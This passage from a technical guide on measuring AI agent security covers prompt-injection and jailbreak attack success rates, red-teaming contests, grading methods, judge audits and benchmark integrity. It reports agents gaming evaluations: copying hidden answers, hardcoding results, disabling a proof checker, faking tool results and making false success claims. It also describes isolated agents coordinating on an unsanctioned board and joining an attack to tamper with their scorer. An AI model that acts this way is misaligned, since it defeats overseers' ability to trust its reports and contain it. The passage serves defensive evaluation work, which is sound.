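After fixing the harness settings, the company with three shortlisted models has to decide how to attack them. An attack success rate depends on what the attacker knows about the agent, how much effort they put in and how many times they can try. An agent with a 10% rate might usually withstand experts who have studied it for a week, or it might sometimes obey a stranger's first crude instruction.

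### What the attacker knows and how hard they try

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. At the highest, the attacker can inspect the model's parameters and internal states. At the next, the attacker can send any input and see the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs. At the lowest, the attacker sees only the finished output. Someone who hides an instruction in an invoice may see even less, because the agent's replies go to the company. But that person could install the same agent and practice on it, so a test can reasonably allow more access than the attacker would have in a real attack.

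Public contests usually give attackers plenty of information. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports the results of the 13-model hijacking contest, in which participants could see the agent's whole conversation. Of their roughly 271,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded, with rates from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model. An attacker who couldn't see why an attempt had failed would probably do worse. But an attempt counted only if the agent both did the harmful thing and concealed it as required, so a company that would lose money whether or not the attack was concealed should expect more damaging attempts than these rates suggest.

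The effort attackers put in can matter just as much. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that in Gray Swan's first contest, in 2024, models from Chinese laboratories often broke within minutes, while those from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours. Skilled contestants could still usually break the stronger models within about a day. A ten-minute test would therefore have shown a large difference between these models, while a two-day test that recorded only whether each model ever broke might have shown none.

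### Fixed attacks, adapted attacks and human red teaming

Testers prepare a fixed attack, such as AgentDojo's standard attack, in advance and use it unchanged on every agent. Fixed attacks take few resources to run and are easy to repeat. Because every agent receives the same text, a difference in scores can't be due to different attacks. But an agent may resist a fixed attack only because its developer has seen it before.

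An adapted attack changes in response to the target. Nasr and colleagues describe a loop in which the attacker proposes several attacks, scores them by how the target responds, and uses the best ones to produce the next batch. Software can run this loop by itself. Human red teamers do the same thing by trial and error and often find attacks that software misses, but they cost more, and some are much better at it than others.

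CAISI's AgentDojo study of January 2025 shows that fixed attacks can make a model look more secure than it is. Newly built attacks raised the success rate from 11% to 81%. On the older attacks, the late-2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had looked much more secure than its predecessor. Red teamers developed the new attacks using only tasks from AgentDojo's office environment, but the attacks also worked in the travel, Slack and banking environments. An attacker who has studied the model may therefore not need to know much about the company that uses it.

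Later that year, Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defenses, but adapted attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of them. Two of the defenses are meant to keep an agent focused on its user's request. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while an automated search succeeded more than 95% of the time. In a contest with over 500 participants, people found 265 successful attacks against one of these two defenses and 178 against the other.

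These results can't rank the 12 defenses. Nasr and colleagues picked the attack they expected to work best on each defense, kept its original benchmark and didn't tightly limit computing power. They wanted to know whether a defense could be broken at all, and they warn that the attack success rates aren't necessarily comparable. A buyer can conclude that a near-zero rate against old attacks is weak evidence of security, but not that a defense with a 98% rate is worse than one with a 95% rate.

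### Arena's board: one run or five

*首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes the first agent safety leaderboard from Arena, a company best known for ranking models by users' blind votes. Arena published a preview of the leaderboard on December 3, 2026. It chose 735 harmful requests from 180,000 real conversations, covering cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy. It gave each request to each of 15 open-weight models five times, for a total of 55,125 runs. The agents worked in a sandbox with no network connection, and other models judged whether the agents had helped.

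On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs. Inkling 2 Small had the lowest rate, 3.6%, followed by Kimi K3.1 Pro with 8.4%. MiniMax M3.1 Flash had the highest, 44.2%.

The rates are much higher if one success in five runs is enough. By this measure the average rises to 28.8% and MiniMax's rate to 68.3%. But the increase is smaller than a simple calculation would predict. If MiniMax had an independent 44.2% chance of complying on every run, whatever the request, the five-run rate would be

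$$1-(1-0.442)^5\approx 0.946$$

or about 95%. The gap arises because compliance is concentrated in certain requests. MiniMax is much more likely to comply with some of them than with others, so repeating a refused request often brings another refusal. The requests that it complied with at least once succeeded in 3.2 of their five runs on average.

More generally, let $p_i$ be the chance that an agent complies with request $i$ on a single run, and let $N$ be the number of requests. If repeated runs of the same request are independent, the two expected rates are

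$$R_1=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_5=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^5\right]$$

The five-run rate depends on how the chances vary from request to request, which can't be determined from the one-run rate. For example, three hypothetical agents could have the same one-run rate but very different five-run rates.

| How the agent behaves | One run | At least once in five |
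|---|---|---|
| Always complies with 44.2% of requests, never with the rest | 44.2% | 44.2% |
| Has a 64.3% chance of complying with 68.7% of requests, never complies with the rest | 44.2% | 68.3% |
| Has a 44.2% chance of complying with any request | 44.2% | 94.6% |

The second agent reproduces MiniMax's two scores, but many other patterns would too. A one-run rate of 44.2% is compatible with any five-run rate from 44.2% to 94.6%, so nobody can convert one score into the other.

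The number of tries can also reverse a ranking. Suppose one agent always complies with the same 20% of requests, and another has a 10% chance of complying with any request on each try. With one try per request, the second agent is safer because it complies with about 10% of requests, compared with 20% for the first. With five tries, the second agent complies at least once with about 41% of requests, while the first still complies with 20%.

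A hub can avoid the problem by publishing how many runs succeeded for each request. If $c$ of $n$ runs succeeded, the chance that $k$ runs picked at random from them include at least one success is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

For a request that succeeded in two of five runs, this gives 40% for one try, 70% for two and 100% for four. Averaging over all requests gives the score for any number of tries up to $n$, so five runs can't give a ten-try score.

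The right number of tries depends on how many chances the attacker would have. A criminal who can email the company an invoice every week has dozens of chances, so the invoice agent needs a score based on many tries. An attacker who has to break into a supplier's computer to plant each instruction may have only one chance.

### What Arena's five runs leave out

Arena's preview had no human follow-up, so the five-run rate only covers repeating the request word for word. A person who rewords a refused request or breaks it into smaller parts might succeed more often.

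The average also depends on the mix of requests. Models complied with 18.9% of the fraud requests and 11.6% of those about cyberattacks. A leaderboard with a larger share of fraud requests would have a higher average even if the models behaved the same way.

All the requests came from users, so the results don't show how the same models respond to planted instructions. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests this by hiding attacks based on real incidents in long business tasks. Attacks succeeded 50.0% of the time against Kimi K3.1 Pro and 30.0% against Inkling 2 Small. Kimi was the second safest of 15 models on Arena's board but came 19th out of 22 on PromptArmor's. The two boards don't contradict each other, because their tasks differ in many ways. PromptArmor is also a security company with an interest in showing that agents are vulnerable. A company whose agent reads strangers' invoices should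 give more weight to the test with planted instructions.

Arena has so far tested only open-weight models. It plans to test closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini by the same method.

### Acting before refusing

Unlike a chatbot, an agent may already have used a tool by the time it refuses. In 29.5% of cases on Arena's board, the agent refused after taking at least one action. It is unclear from 凤凰网's report whether this is a share of all runs or only of those that ended in refusal. If it is a share of refusals, and every run ended in either compliance or refusal, then the agent still acted before refusing in about a quarter of all runs.

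Agents that began by calling a tool complied 26.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% for those that began with text. Given the 15% average, about half of all runs must have started with a tool call. An agent that is about to refuse will usually start by writing the refusal, so these figures don't show that forcing an agent to write something first would make it safer.

The actions an agent takes before refusing a request differ in how much they matter. Listing the files in a folder does no damage, but sending an email can't be undone. A test that checks only the agent's final message would count both runs as refusals, so benchmarks should report the compliance rate together with how often agents act before refusing.

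### What it costs to break a model's safeguards

Counting attempts doesn't distinguish an attack that took a day to build from one that took ten seconds. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, instead estimates the cost of finding an attack. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested how well safeguards stop models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber attacks.

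The researchers collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, such as ways of framing a request or following up on a reply. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program assembled 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red teamer put together another 500. The researchers tested every model on the same 1,500 combinations.

To save money, the team tested each combination in three stages. It first tried eight harmful requests in each of the five domains, and continued in a domain only if the model complied with at least half. The second stage used 24 new requests and the same 50% threshold, and the third used all 72 requests in the domain. The team counted a combination as a universal jailbreak, meaning one that an attacker can reuse for most requests of that kind, if it worked on at least 75% of the 72.

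| Model | Found among 1,000 random combinations | Found among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |

The last two costs come from FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). They are statistical lower bounds, and the true costs could be far higher.

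Random search finds a universal jailbreak about once in 16 combinations on Grok 4.5 and about once in 56 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which explains most of the difference in price. The expert red teamer's combinations worked 77% of the time on Grok, about 12 times as often as random ones, and 46% of the time on Gemini, about 26 times as often. The published prices therefore overstate what a skilled attacker with the same tools would pay.

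The dollar figures may be too low for someone without FAR.AI's software, which the estimate assumes the attacker already has. Timm and colleagues treat them as a way to compare models, not as a market price. They also left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies. The expert chose from the same fixed building blocks without tailoring the set to any model, so Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol have shown resistance only to prepared attacks.

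FAR.AI's leaderboard tests models' safeguards more than it tests agents. Its judges check whether a reply contains dangerous information, not what the model does with tools in a working environment. For the invoice company, a low price is a warning that an employee could misuse the model inside the agent, but it is not a direct estimate of how often a planted instruction would change a supplier's account number.

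### Breaks per attempt in public contests

Gray Swan measures effort in its contests by counting attempts. Its figures from November 2026 show 157,308 breaks in 5.7 million attempts, or 2.8%. In the contest it held from November 16 to 27, the rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. On average, a break took about 330 attempts on the first model and nine on the second.

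Success varied widely between attackers, which the averages don't show. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants achieved a break. The average participant made about 1,260 attempts, and if everyone had made that many, each with a 2.8% chance of success, practically everyone would have achieved one. Success was concentrated in certain people, as it was in certain requests in Arena. A per-attempt break rate therefore depends partly on who enters the contest. Kahn reports that attacking agents now takes more technical skill than attacking chatbots did, and that fewer people are able and willing to do it. If the best attackers leave, the break rate may fall even if the models haven't improved.

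The meaning of "attempt" also varies. In the November figures, Gray Swan counts each message from a participant as an attempt, so someone who needs ten messages to break a model has made ten attempts. For an earlier contest with eight models, Gray Swan reported 4,389 successes in 64,844 submissions, or 6.8%. The models produced 606,345 replies during that contest, so the success rate per reply was only 0.7%. A break was also harder to achieve in that contest because an attack had to work on all of several test cases.

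Comparing rates from different contests is risky. In the spring of 2025, a contest on 22 models produced 62,000 breaks in 1.8 million attempts, or 3.4%, according to Gray Swan (2025). That is slightly above the later figure of 2.8%, but the models, goals and participants had all changed. Comparisons within a single contest are much fairer. Gray Swan hides the models' names so that participants can't save their best efforts for a famous one, though they may still spend more time on whichever model seems weakest.

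### Identical attacks or equal effort

If every agent faces the same attacks, another laboratory can repeat the comparison and check the result. But developers learn about published attacks, and scores on them improve faster than real security does. Zou (2025), in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, argues that such tests create a false sense of security. Attacks adapted to each agent are closer to what a determined criminal would do, but a high success rate may then only mean that the red team happened to think of a better attack for that agent.

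Reusing attacks from a contest is a partial solution, since they are new and known to work, but the results depend heavily on which models the attacks were collected from. In the 13-model contest, attacks that had beaten the most robust models worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks that had beaten vulnerable models rarely worked on robust ones. A set collected from a weak model would therefore make stronger agents look secure.

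A set of attacks collected from one of the agents being compared would be unfair to that agent, because every attack has already worked on it at least once. CAISI's 81% is high partly for a similar reason, since its red team built the attacks for the model it was testing. For a fixed set, the company should choose attacks that worked on a robust model outside its shortlist.

When attacks are adapted to each agent, the attackers should put the same effort into each one rather than use the same text. The same people or program should attack every agent, with the same access, time limit and number of tries. They should also vary the order of the agents from day to day, since they will have learned a lot by the time they reach the later ones. As in CAISI's study, they should develop the attacks on some tasks and measure the success rate on others. Otherwise the score will include attacks that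 work only on the task they were developed on, such as a single invoice.

The company can run both kinds of test if it keeps the fixed one small. Testing three agents on 40 planted instructions, with five tries at each, takes 600 runs. The fixed attacks give a comparison that others can repeat, and the adapted ones show how much of each agent's apparent security remains under a serious attempt to break it. If the two tests rank the agents differently, the company should publish both rankings, because averaging them would hide the disagreement.

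New contest rounds can supply fresh attacks. Gray Swan repeated its prompt injection contest several times between late 2025 and August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). To compare a new agent with an old one, the tester has to run both on the new attacks, because the old agent's score came from different ones.

### What to report beside every rate

A single average can conceal the attacks that matter most. Cisco recommends that developers publish success rates for each family of attack when they release a model. CAISI makes a similar point about the attacker's goals. Its five injection tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program, and the average success rate weighted them equally. Running the program was among the most harmful tasks and had a high success rate, so readers would want to see that rate separately.

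The invented entries below show what the invoice company could publish for one agent.

| What to report | Fixed attacks | Adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 40 instructions that worked on a model outside the shortlist, October 2026 | Two red teamers, working on this agent |
| Attacker's knowledge | None about this agent | Harness, tools and full conversations |
| Effort | None after collection | Ten hours per agent |
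| One attempt | One invoice processed from a fresh start | The same |
| Success | Account number changed, even if the agent warned the user | The same |
| Success rate, one try | 6% | 19% |
| Success rate, any of five tries | 10% | 35% |
| Highest rate for one family of attack, one try | 15%, false approvals | 42%, false approvals |
| Acted on the instruction before refusing it | 4% of runs | 9% of runs |

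## Deciding whether a run was safe

An attack success rate also depends on how the tester decides whether an attack succeeded. Suppose the invoice agent enters all twelve invoices correctly but follows the planted line and changes the supplier's account number. An automatic payment goes to the new account before the agent detects its mistake, restores the old number and reports that the job is finished. Four common scoring methods can give this run different results.

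| Method | What it examines | Likely result for this run |
|---|---|---|
| Final-state check | The ledger and supplier list after the run ends | Safe, because both are correct |
| Action rules | Each action, compared with rules such as "no account change without approval" | Unsafe, if a rule covers the way the agent made the change |
| Written rubric | A list of criteria that a person or model marks as met or not met | Depends on whether any criterion covers temporary changes |
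| Judge's overall verdict | The record of the run | Uncertain, because the judge may excuse a mistake that the agent corrected |

### What each method misses

Final-state checks need few resources and give the same result every time, but they miss harm that leaves no trace in the final state. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that their tests in *VeriHarm-Bench* can't detect when a coding agent opens a file to every user and later restores the permissions.

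A tester can catch more unsafe behavior by recording events outside the agent's computer. *V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that installs a malicious software package, which secretly sends passwords to an outside server. The transcript may show only an ordinary installation command and a success message, but the outside server's log shows that it received the passwords. The benchmark's checks therefore read such logs as well as files and databases.

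Action rules can catch temporary changes. *ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) uses them to check, for example, whether a web agent opened a forbidden page or asked before deleting a record. But rules only cover actions that somebody anticipated. If the invoice company's rule checks only the tool for editing suppliers, an agent that edits the underlying file with a script will get past it. Rules can also be too strict. *ST-WebAgentBench* measures how similar the text of an agent's request for permission is to a template, so an agent that asks clearly but in unusual words could fail.

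A rubric can cover things that are hard to check with code, such as whether the agent warned the user about the suspicious line. It misses any harm its criteria don't cover, and a badly worded criterion can mix safety with completeness, as some of ShellBench's do.

A judge can detect harm that nobody anticipated, but only if the record contains evidence of it. In the installation example, the judge would find nothing wrong. The agent's own words can also mislead the judge. Feng and colleagues found that agents sometimes explicitly recognized a risk and took the harmful action anyway, so a judge that gives credit for a warning may pass an unsafe run.

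For most tasks, it makes sense to use code to detect any harm that leaves a definite trace, such as a payment, and a judge to assess questions of wording. The tester should publish the two results separately so that readers can see how much of the outcome depends on the judge.

### How often judges are wrong

Judge error depends heavily on the question the judge is given. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) asked a GPT-5.5 judge a narrow question, whether there was a concrete defect behind an agent's false claim of success. Measured against human labels, the judge's F1 score was 0.97 on runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.96 on runs by GPT-5.6 Sol. F1 combines precision, the share of the judge's positive verdicts that are right, with recall, the share of true cases it finds.

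Judges do much worse when they have to detect the false claims themselves. Sediqin and colleagues cite research by Advani and colleagues in which confident language misled the judges, and no setup had an AUROC above 0.65. AUROC is the chance that a judge rates a random false claim as more suspicious than a random true one, so guessing would give 0.5.

Agreement figures also need care when nearly all the runs have the same label. Human annotators agreed on 36 of 40 false claims by GPT-5.6 Sol, or 90%. But 38 of the 40 had the same label, so they would have agreed on about 86% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance:

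$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.90-0.86}{1-0.86}\approx 0.29$$

The annotators rarely disagreed, but their kappa was only 0.29 because the labels were lopsided. Sediqin and colleagues therefore also report a kappa of 0.80, adjusted for this imbalance. Publishing the full counts lets readers see why the two figures differ.

Even a fairly accurate judge can distort a comparison if harm is rare. Suppose a judge catches 90% of unsafe runs and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. If 20 of an agent's 1,000 runs are unsafe, the judge will flag about 18 of them and 49 safe runs, for a measured rate of 6.7% instead of 2%. A second agent with a true rate of 5% would have a measured rate of about 9.3%. The second agent's true rate is 2.5 times the first's, but its measured rate is only about 1.4 times as high.

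### Auditing a judge against human labels

The steps below combine practices from several of these studies.

1. Write down what counts as a violation, with examples of borderline cases. Chen and colleagues gave their annotators three yes-or-no questions and examples of each answer.
2. Pick runs at random from every agent, including runs that the judge passed. Checking only flagged runs measures precision but can't show how much harm the judge missed. The human review of ToolEmu's results, for example, covered only the failures it had found.
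3. Have at least two people label each run without seeing the judge's verdict or the agent's name. Record how often they agree before they discuss their differences.
4. Compare the judge with the settled labels, and calculate precision and recall for each agent separately. If the sample has a larger share of flagged runs than the full test, weight the results to correct for this.
5. Plant cases with known answers. Sediqin and colleagues inserted correct answers that the agent hadn't worked out into runs that their detector had cleared. The detector caught 36 of 38 when nothing in the run accounted for the answer, but only 2 of 45 when a program in the run had written it.
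6. Fix the judge's model and prompt, and repeat the audit if either changes. Running the judge three times and taking the majority verdict reduces random errors, but not errors that it makes every time.

### Why safety needs a measure of usefulness

As the invoice example showed, a low rate of violations may only mean that the agent refused the work or couldn't do it. Levy and colleagues address this with completion under policy, the original version of the safe completion rate. As before, $C_t$ records whether the agent completed task $t$. Compliance depends on $V_d^t$, the number of violations in each of six categories: consent, access boundaries, strict execution, conflicts between rules, security and error handling. Over $T$ tasks, the score is

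$$\text{CuP}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}C_t\,\mathbf{1}\Big[\sum_d V_d^t=0\Big]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the agent committed no violations at all, and 0 otherwise.

Levy and colleagues tested three web agents built on GPT-4o. The last column below divides completion under policy by the completion rate.

| Agent | Completed | Completed under policy | Share of completed tasks with no violation |
|---|---|---|---|
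| Agent Workflow Memory | 34% | 20% | 59% |
| WorkArena Legacy | 26% | 15% | 58% |
| WebVoyager | 12.8% | 10.3% | 80% |

WebVoyager looks the most compliant in the last column because, as Levy and colleagues explain, it seldom got far enough for the policies to apply. It completed the fewest tasks under policy, so a buyer who saw only the last column might choose the worst-performing agent.

Completion under policy also depends on how many policies the tester writes. It fell from 18.2% on tasks with one active policy to 7.1% on those with five or more, while the raw completion rate hardly changed. The same agent can therefore score very differently on two benchmarks with different numbers of policies. Levy and colleagues also counted the best of three attempts, which raises these figures. When they required success and compliance on every attempt, Agent Workflow Memory's score dropped from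 20% to 5%.

Feng and colleagues separate ability from safety differently, by pairing each of their 212 risky coding tasks with a harmless twin that involves the same kind of work but has no trap. They count a risky task toward an agent's safety score only if the agent completed its twin. Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code completed 92.0% of the twins and did verified harm on 20.9% of the eligible risky tasks, so a lack of ability can't explain its safe results.

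This method makes harm rates harder to compare between agents. A weaker agent fails more twins, so its harm rate covers fewer tasks, and probably easier ones. A fairer comparison would also report both agents' harm rates on the tasks whose twins they both passed.

### VeriHarm-Bench: 95% completed, 37% completed safely

Chen and colleagues published VeriHarm-Bench in November 2026 to measure what they call "harmful success", when an agent does what the user asked but also causes damage the user didn't ask for. In one task, the user wants a script that adds the contents of one file to another and won't add them twice if it runs again. An agent can meet this requirement by emptying the source file, which the user never asked it to change.

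The researchers started with 200 harmless command-line tasks that already had correctness tests. For each one, a language model changed the wording slightly, either leaving out a detail or giving the agent more freedom, and wrote a test for a particular harm. An agent then tried the new task. If it completed the task and caused the harm, the researchers kept the task. Otherwise the language model revised the task's wording and harm test, up to five proposals. This produced 1,046 candidates, and two judge models helped select the best 150.

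Four stronger models that had played no part in building the benchmark then tried each task once, all in the same agent harness.

| Model | Completed | Completed with harm | Completed safely | Harm in any run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.7% | 72.0% | 26.7% | 73.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.3% | 56.2% | 41.1% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 89.3% | 53.7% | 35.6% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3% | 50.7% | 44.7% | 53.3% |
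| **Overall** | **95.1%** | **58.2%** | **37.0%** | **60.7%** |

The share of successful runs that did the designated harm is

$$\frac{58.2}{95.1}\approx 0.61$$

Roughly six in ten successful runs were harmful. A leaderboard that showed only task completion would rank Claude Opus 4.8 first, although that model did the most harm.

Agents may do less harm than this in ordinary work. Chen and colleagues kept only tasks on which an earlier agent had already done the harm, so the rate is high by design. In ShellBench, whose tasks come from real user requests, only about 11% of correct runs were unsafe. VeriHarm-Bench shows that stronger models often make the same mistakes as weaker ones, but it doesn't measure how often the situations that lead to those mistakes arise.

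Some of the harm tests may also be wrong. Three people reviewed 25 of the 150 tasks, and the majority considered 21 of them valid. If the other tasks are similar, around one in six has an unrealistic request, a harm test that doesn't work, or an outcome that the user might have wanted. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 35%. Each task also tests for only one harm, so an agent could do different damage and still pass.

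### What a joint score hides

Safe completion gives zero to every run that isn't both complete and safe, so an agent that stops and asks for help gets the same score as one that deletes the user's files and then fails. Kapoor and colleagues make this point about web benchmarks, which give zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks the user's credit card details.

Harm in failed runs is therefore invisible in the joint score, and also in VeriHarm-Bench's harmful success rate. It can be worked out from the table by subtracting harmful successes from all harmful runs and dividing by the share of runs that failed:

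$$\frac{60.7-58.2}{100-95.1}=\frac{2.5}{4.9}\approx 0.51$$

About half of the failed runs also did the designated harm. The percentages correspond to 15 of 29 failures, so the figure is rough, but it shows that an agent can fail its task and still do harm.

The joint score can also differ between two agents that do harm about equally often. Claude Opus 5 completed 41.1% of tasks safely and GPT-5.5 Pro 35.6%, but they did harm in 58.2% and 57.7% of runs. GPT-5.5 Pro scored lower mainly because it failed more tasks without doing harm. The tester can make this difference clear by publishing all four outcomes: completed safely, completed with harm, failed safely and failed with harm.

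### Whether the agent earned its score

A run can pass every test because the agent found the answers or something in the setup revealed them. Kapoor and colleagues looked for such cases in HAL's logs using Docent, a program in which language models search transcripts for specified behavior. They checked a sample of the flagged logs by hand.

In eight cases on AssistantBench, which tests web research, an agent found the benchmark's answers on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, or in a research paper. On two scientific benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their programs to pass the tests. In flight-booking tasks, agents sometimes paid with the wrong credit card, which could be costly for a real customer.

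An official agent harness for TAU-bench, the customer service benchmark, included test questions among the examples it gave the model. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after they had paid for the runs, and they left that harness out of their results.

Evaluators can also use logs to find out why an agent failed. In roughly 40% of failed tasks on three benchmarks, the agent had run into an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file. In a safety test, an obstacle like this could stop an attack and make the agent look secure.

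### The Trust Layer audit

Sediqin and colleagues turned this kind of inspection into four checks on scores that a benchmark has already recorded:

- Does the benchmark's own grader still give a pass when it runs again on the saved output?
- Can the answer be traced to work that the agent did?
- Did the agent avoid making a seriously false claim of success?
- Do five runs of the same task all give the same result?

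They applied the checks to 108 professional tasks from Agents' Last Exam and 66 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench, with five agents on each benchmark. For Agents' Last Exam, they repeated 50 of the 108 tasks and counted only the passing runs among those. The table sums their results across agents. A passing run can fail more than one check.

| Result | Agents' Last Exam | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
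| Recorded passes | 84 | 180 |
| Failed re-grading | 34 | 24 |
| Failed tracing | 31 | 19 |
| Seriously false claim | 7 | 12 |
| Result changed between runs | 20 | 68 |
| **Cleared all four checks** | **19 (22.6%)** | **76 (42.2%)** |

Not every pass that failed a check involved cheating. On Terminal-Bench the most common problem was an unstable result, which may only mean the agent was lucky in the recorded run. Some passes on Agents' Last Exam failed because the grader couldn't run again offline. Without those tasks, the share of passes that cleared all four checks rises slightly, to 25.7%.

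Most of the rejections came from re-grading and repetition, which use fixed rules rather than a language model judge. Those two checks alone accounted for 50 of the 65 rejected passes on Agents' Last Exam and 90 of the 104 on Terminal-Bench. This makes the low totals more convincing than if they depended on the judge.

Across 97 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, the number of confirmed false claims of success in agents' closing messages ranged from 17 for Claude Opus 5 to 55 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

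Both benchmarks measure capability, but a tester can adapt the checks to safety. For an invoice run recorded as safe, the tester would rerun the scorer, confirm that the agent read the planted line, compare its report with the supplier list and repeat the run. If the agent never opened the seventh invoice, the safe result is no evidence that it can resist the attack.

### Keeping the agent away from the grader

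Agents may try to find out how a test scores them. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents' hacking skills when about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated began communicating on an unsanctioned message board, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that their most common reason for joining was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick or tamper with it. One of the investigators told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026) that the agents kept coordinating even after they had found the answers.

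More than 7% of the transcripts in the investigation contained tool results that agents had deliberately faked. The fakes were obvious trials, but they show that a judge can't always rely on a transcript the agent can influence.

Running the grader in a separate environment removes many of these opportunities. According to *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026), it stops most attempts to read hidden answers, change the grader's files, slip extra files into the grading or write the score directly. Separation doesn't help if the benchmark treats a crashed grader as a pass, or if the test accepts work that doesn't do what the task intended.

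In two cases, an isolated grader gave full marks to an agent that had exploited a flaw in the task. In a mathematics task, the agent's submission contained a setting that switched off part of the proof checker, and the grader loaded that setting along with the proof. In a task about matching customer records, the agent downloaded the hidden answers from a public website and submitted them in the required format. Another agent solved the same task honestly, so passing a flawed task doesn't prove that an agent used the flaw.

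The BenchShield software checks both the task and the run. Before the run, it looks for routes by which the agent could influence its score. During the run, it records events such as file access and the transfer of work to the grader. It then gives one of four verdicts: no problem found, a possible route that the agent didn't use, a violation by the agent, or too little evidence to decide.

The developers tested it against human labels from a collection of 456 runs. It was 96% accurate at distinguishing agents that had exploited a flaw from those that had only had the chance to, compared with 36% for a detector that read only transcripts. Reviewers found reward hacking in 69% of the runs, but the collection includes runs in which someone had prompted the agent to cheat, so this isn't an estimate of how common cheating is.

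### Checking someone else's scores

A reader can usually do the first four checks below with the published report. The others need logs or the benchmark's code.

1. Find the exact event that counts as harm, and whether the scorer would notice it if the agent later undid the change.
2. Look for the completion rate on the same tasks, or on harmless versions of them. Without one, a low harm rate may only mean that the agent did little.
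3. Work out how many runs fall into each of the four outcomes, including harm in failed runs.
4. If a judge scored the runs, look for a comparison with human labels that includes runs the judge passed.
5. Read several logs from runs recorded as safe, and confirm that the agent reached the danger and that its tools worked.
6. Check whether the agent could see or change anything the grader used, and what score a run gets if the grader crashes.
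7. Run the grader again on the saved output, then repeat some of the runs to see whether the results hold.

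## Combining scores into a ranking

The invoice company now has several scores for each of its three agents, covering planted instructions, fraud requests, accidents and finished work. To rank the agents, it has to decide which differences in score are large enough to count, and how far a good score on one test can make up for a bad score on another.

### How many runs it takes to tell two agents apart

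In their May 2026 test of whether benchmarks agree, Li and colleagues ran 50 AgentHarm tasks on each model. GPT-5.4 had two unsafe results (4%) and GLM-5.1 had six (12%). The 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well, is 1% to 13% for GPT-5.4 and 6% to 24% for GLM-5.1.

Two agents can differ even if their intervals overlap, so it is better to test the difference directly. The gap is 8 points, with an interval from about −3 to 19. If the two agents were equally safe, a gap at least this large would appear in about a quarter of such tests.

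A tester can work out in advance how many runs each agent needs. If the true rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number is roughly

$$n\approx 7.85\times\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}=7.85\times\frac{0.0384+0.1056}{0.08^2}\approx 177$$

The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Telling a 4% rate from a 12% rate therefore takes about 180 runs per agent, and the number rises quickly as the rates get closer.

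| True rates of the two agents | Runs needed per agent |
|---|---|
| 20% and 40% | 80 |
| 4% and 12% | 180 |
| 5% and 10% | 430 |
| 4% and 6% | 1,860 |

These figures assume that every run is independent. Repeating a task adds less information than running a new one, because an agent that fails a task once is more likely to fail it again. With $k$ tasks, $r$ runs of each and a correlation of $\rho$ between runs of the same task, the test is worth about

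$$\frac{kr}{1+(r-1)\rho}$$

independent runs. For 36 tasks with five runs each and a correlation of 0.5, that is 60 instead of 180. Giving every agent the same tasks and comparing the results task by task can recover some of the lost precision.

Comparing many agents also makes it more likely that some gap will look significant by chance. Excluding Grok 4.20, the models' AgentHarm scores ranged from 4% to 20%. If the best and worst of these ten models had the same underlying score, a comparison of just those two would show a gap this large about 3% of the time. But ten models make 45 pairs, and the largest of 45 gaps will often look significant even when the models don't differ. AgentHarm clearly separated Grok from the rest, but 50 tasks were too few to rank the other ten.

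### Twelve models on four benchmarks

For the full test, Li and colleagues ran AgentHarm, AgentDojo and InjecAgent on twelve models through OpenRouter. For the fourth benchmark, ODCV-Bench, they used the scores its developers had published. The AgentDojo test had 50 cases from each of five environments, but only five models completed the fifth environment. GPT-5.4 judged every model's AgentHarm runs, including its own.

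The table shows the percentage of unsafe results as published.

| Model | AgentHarm (misuse) | AgentDojo (injection) | InjecAgent (injection) | ODCV-Bench (targets) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
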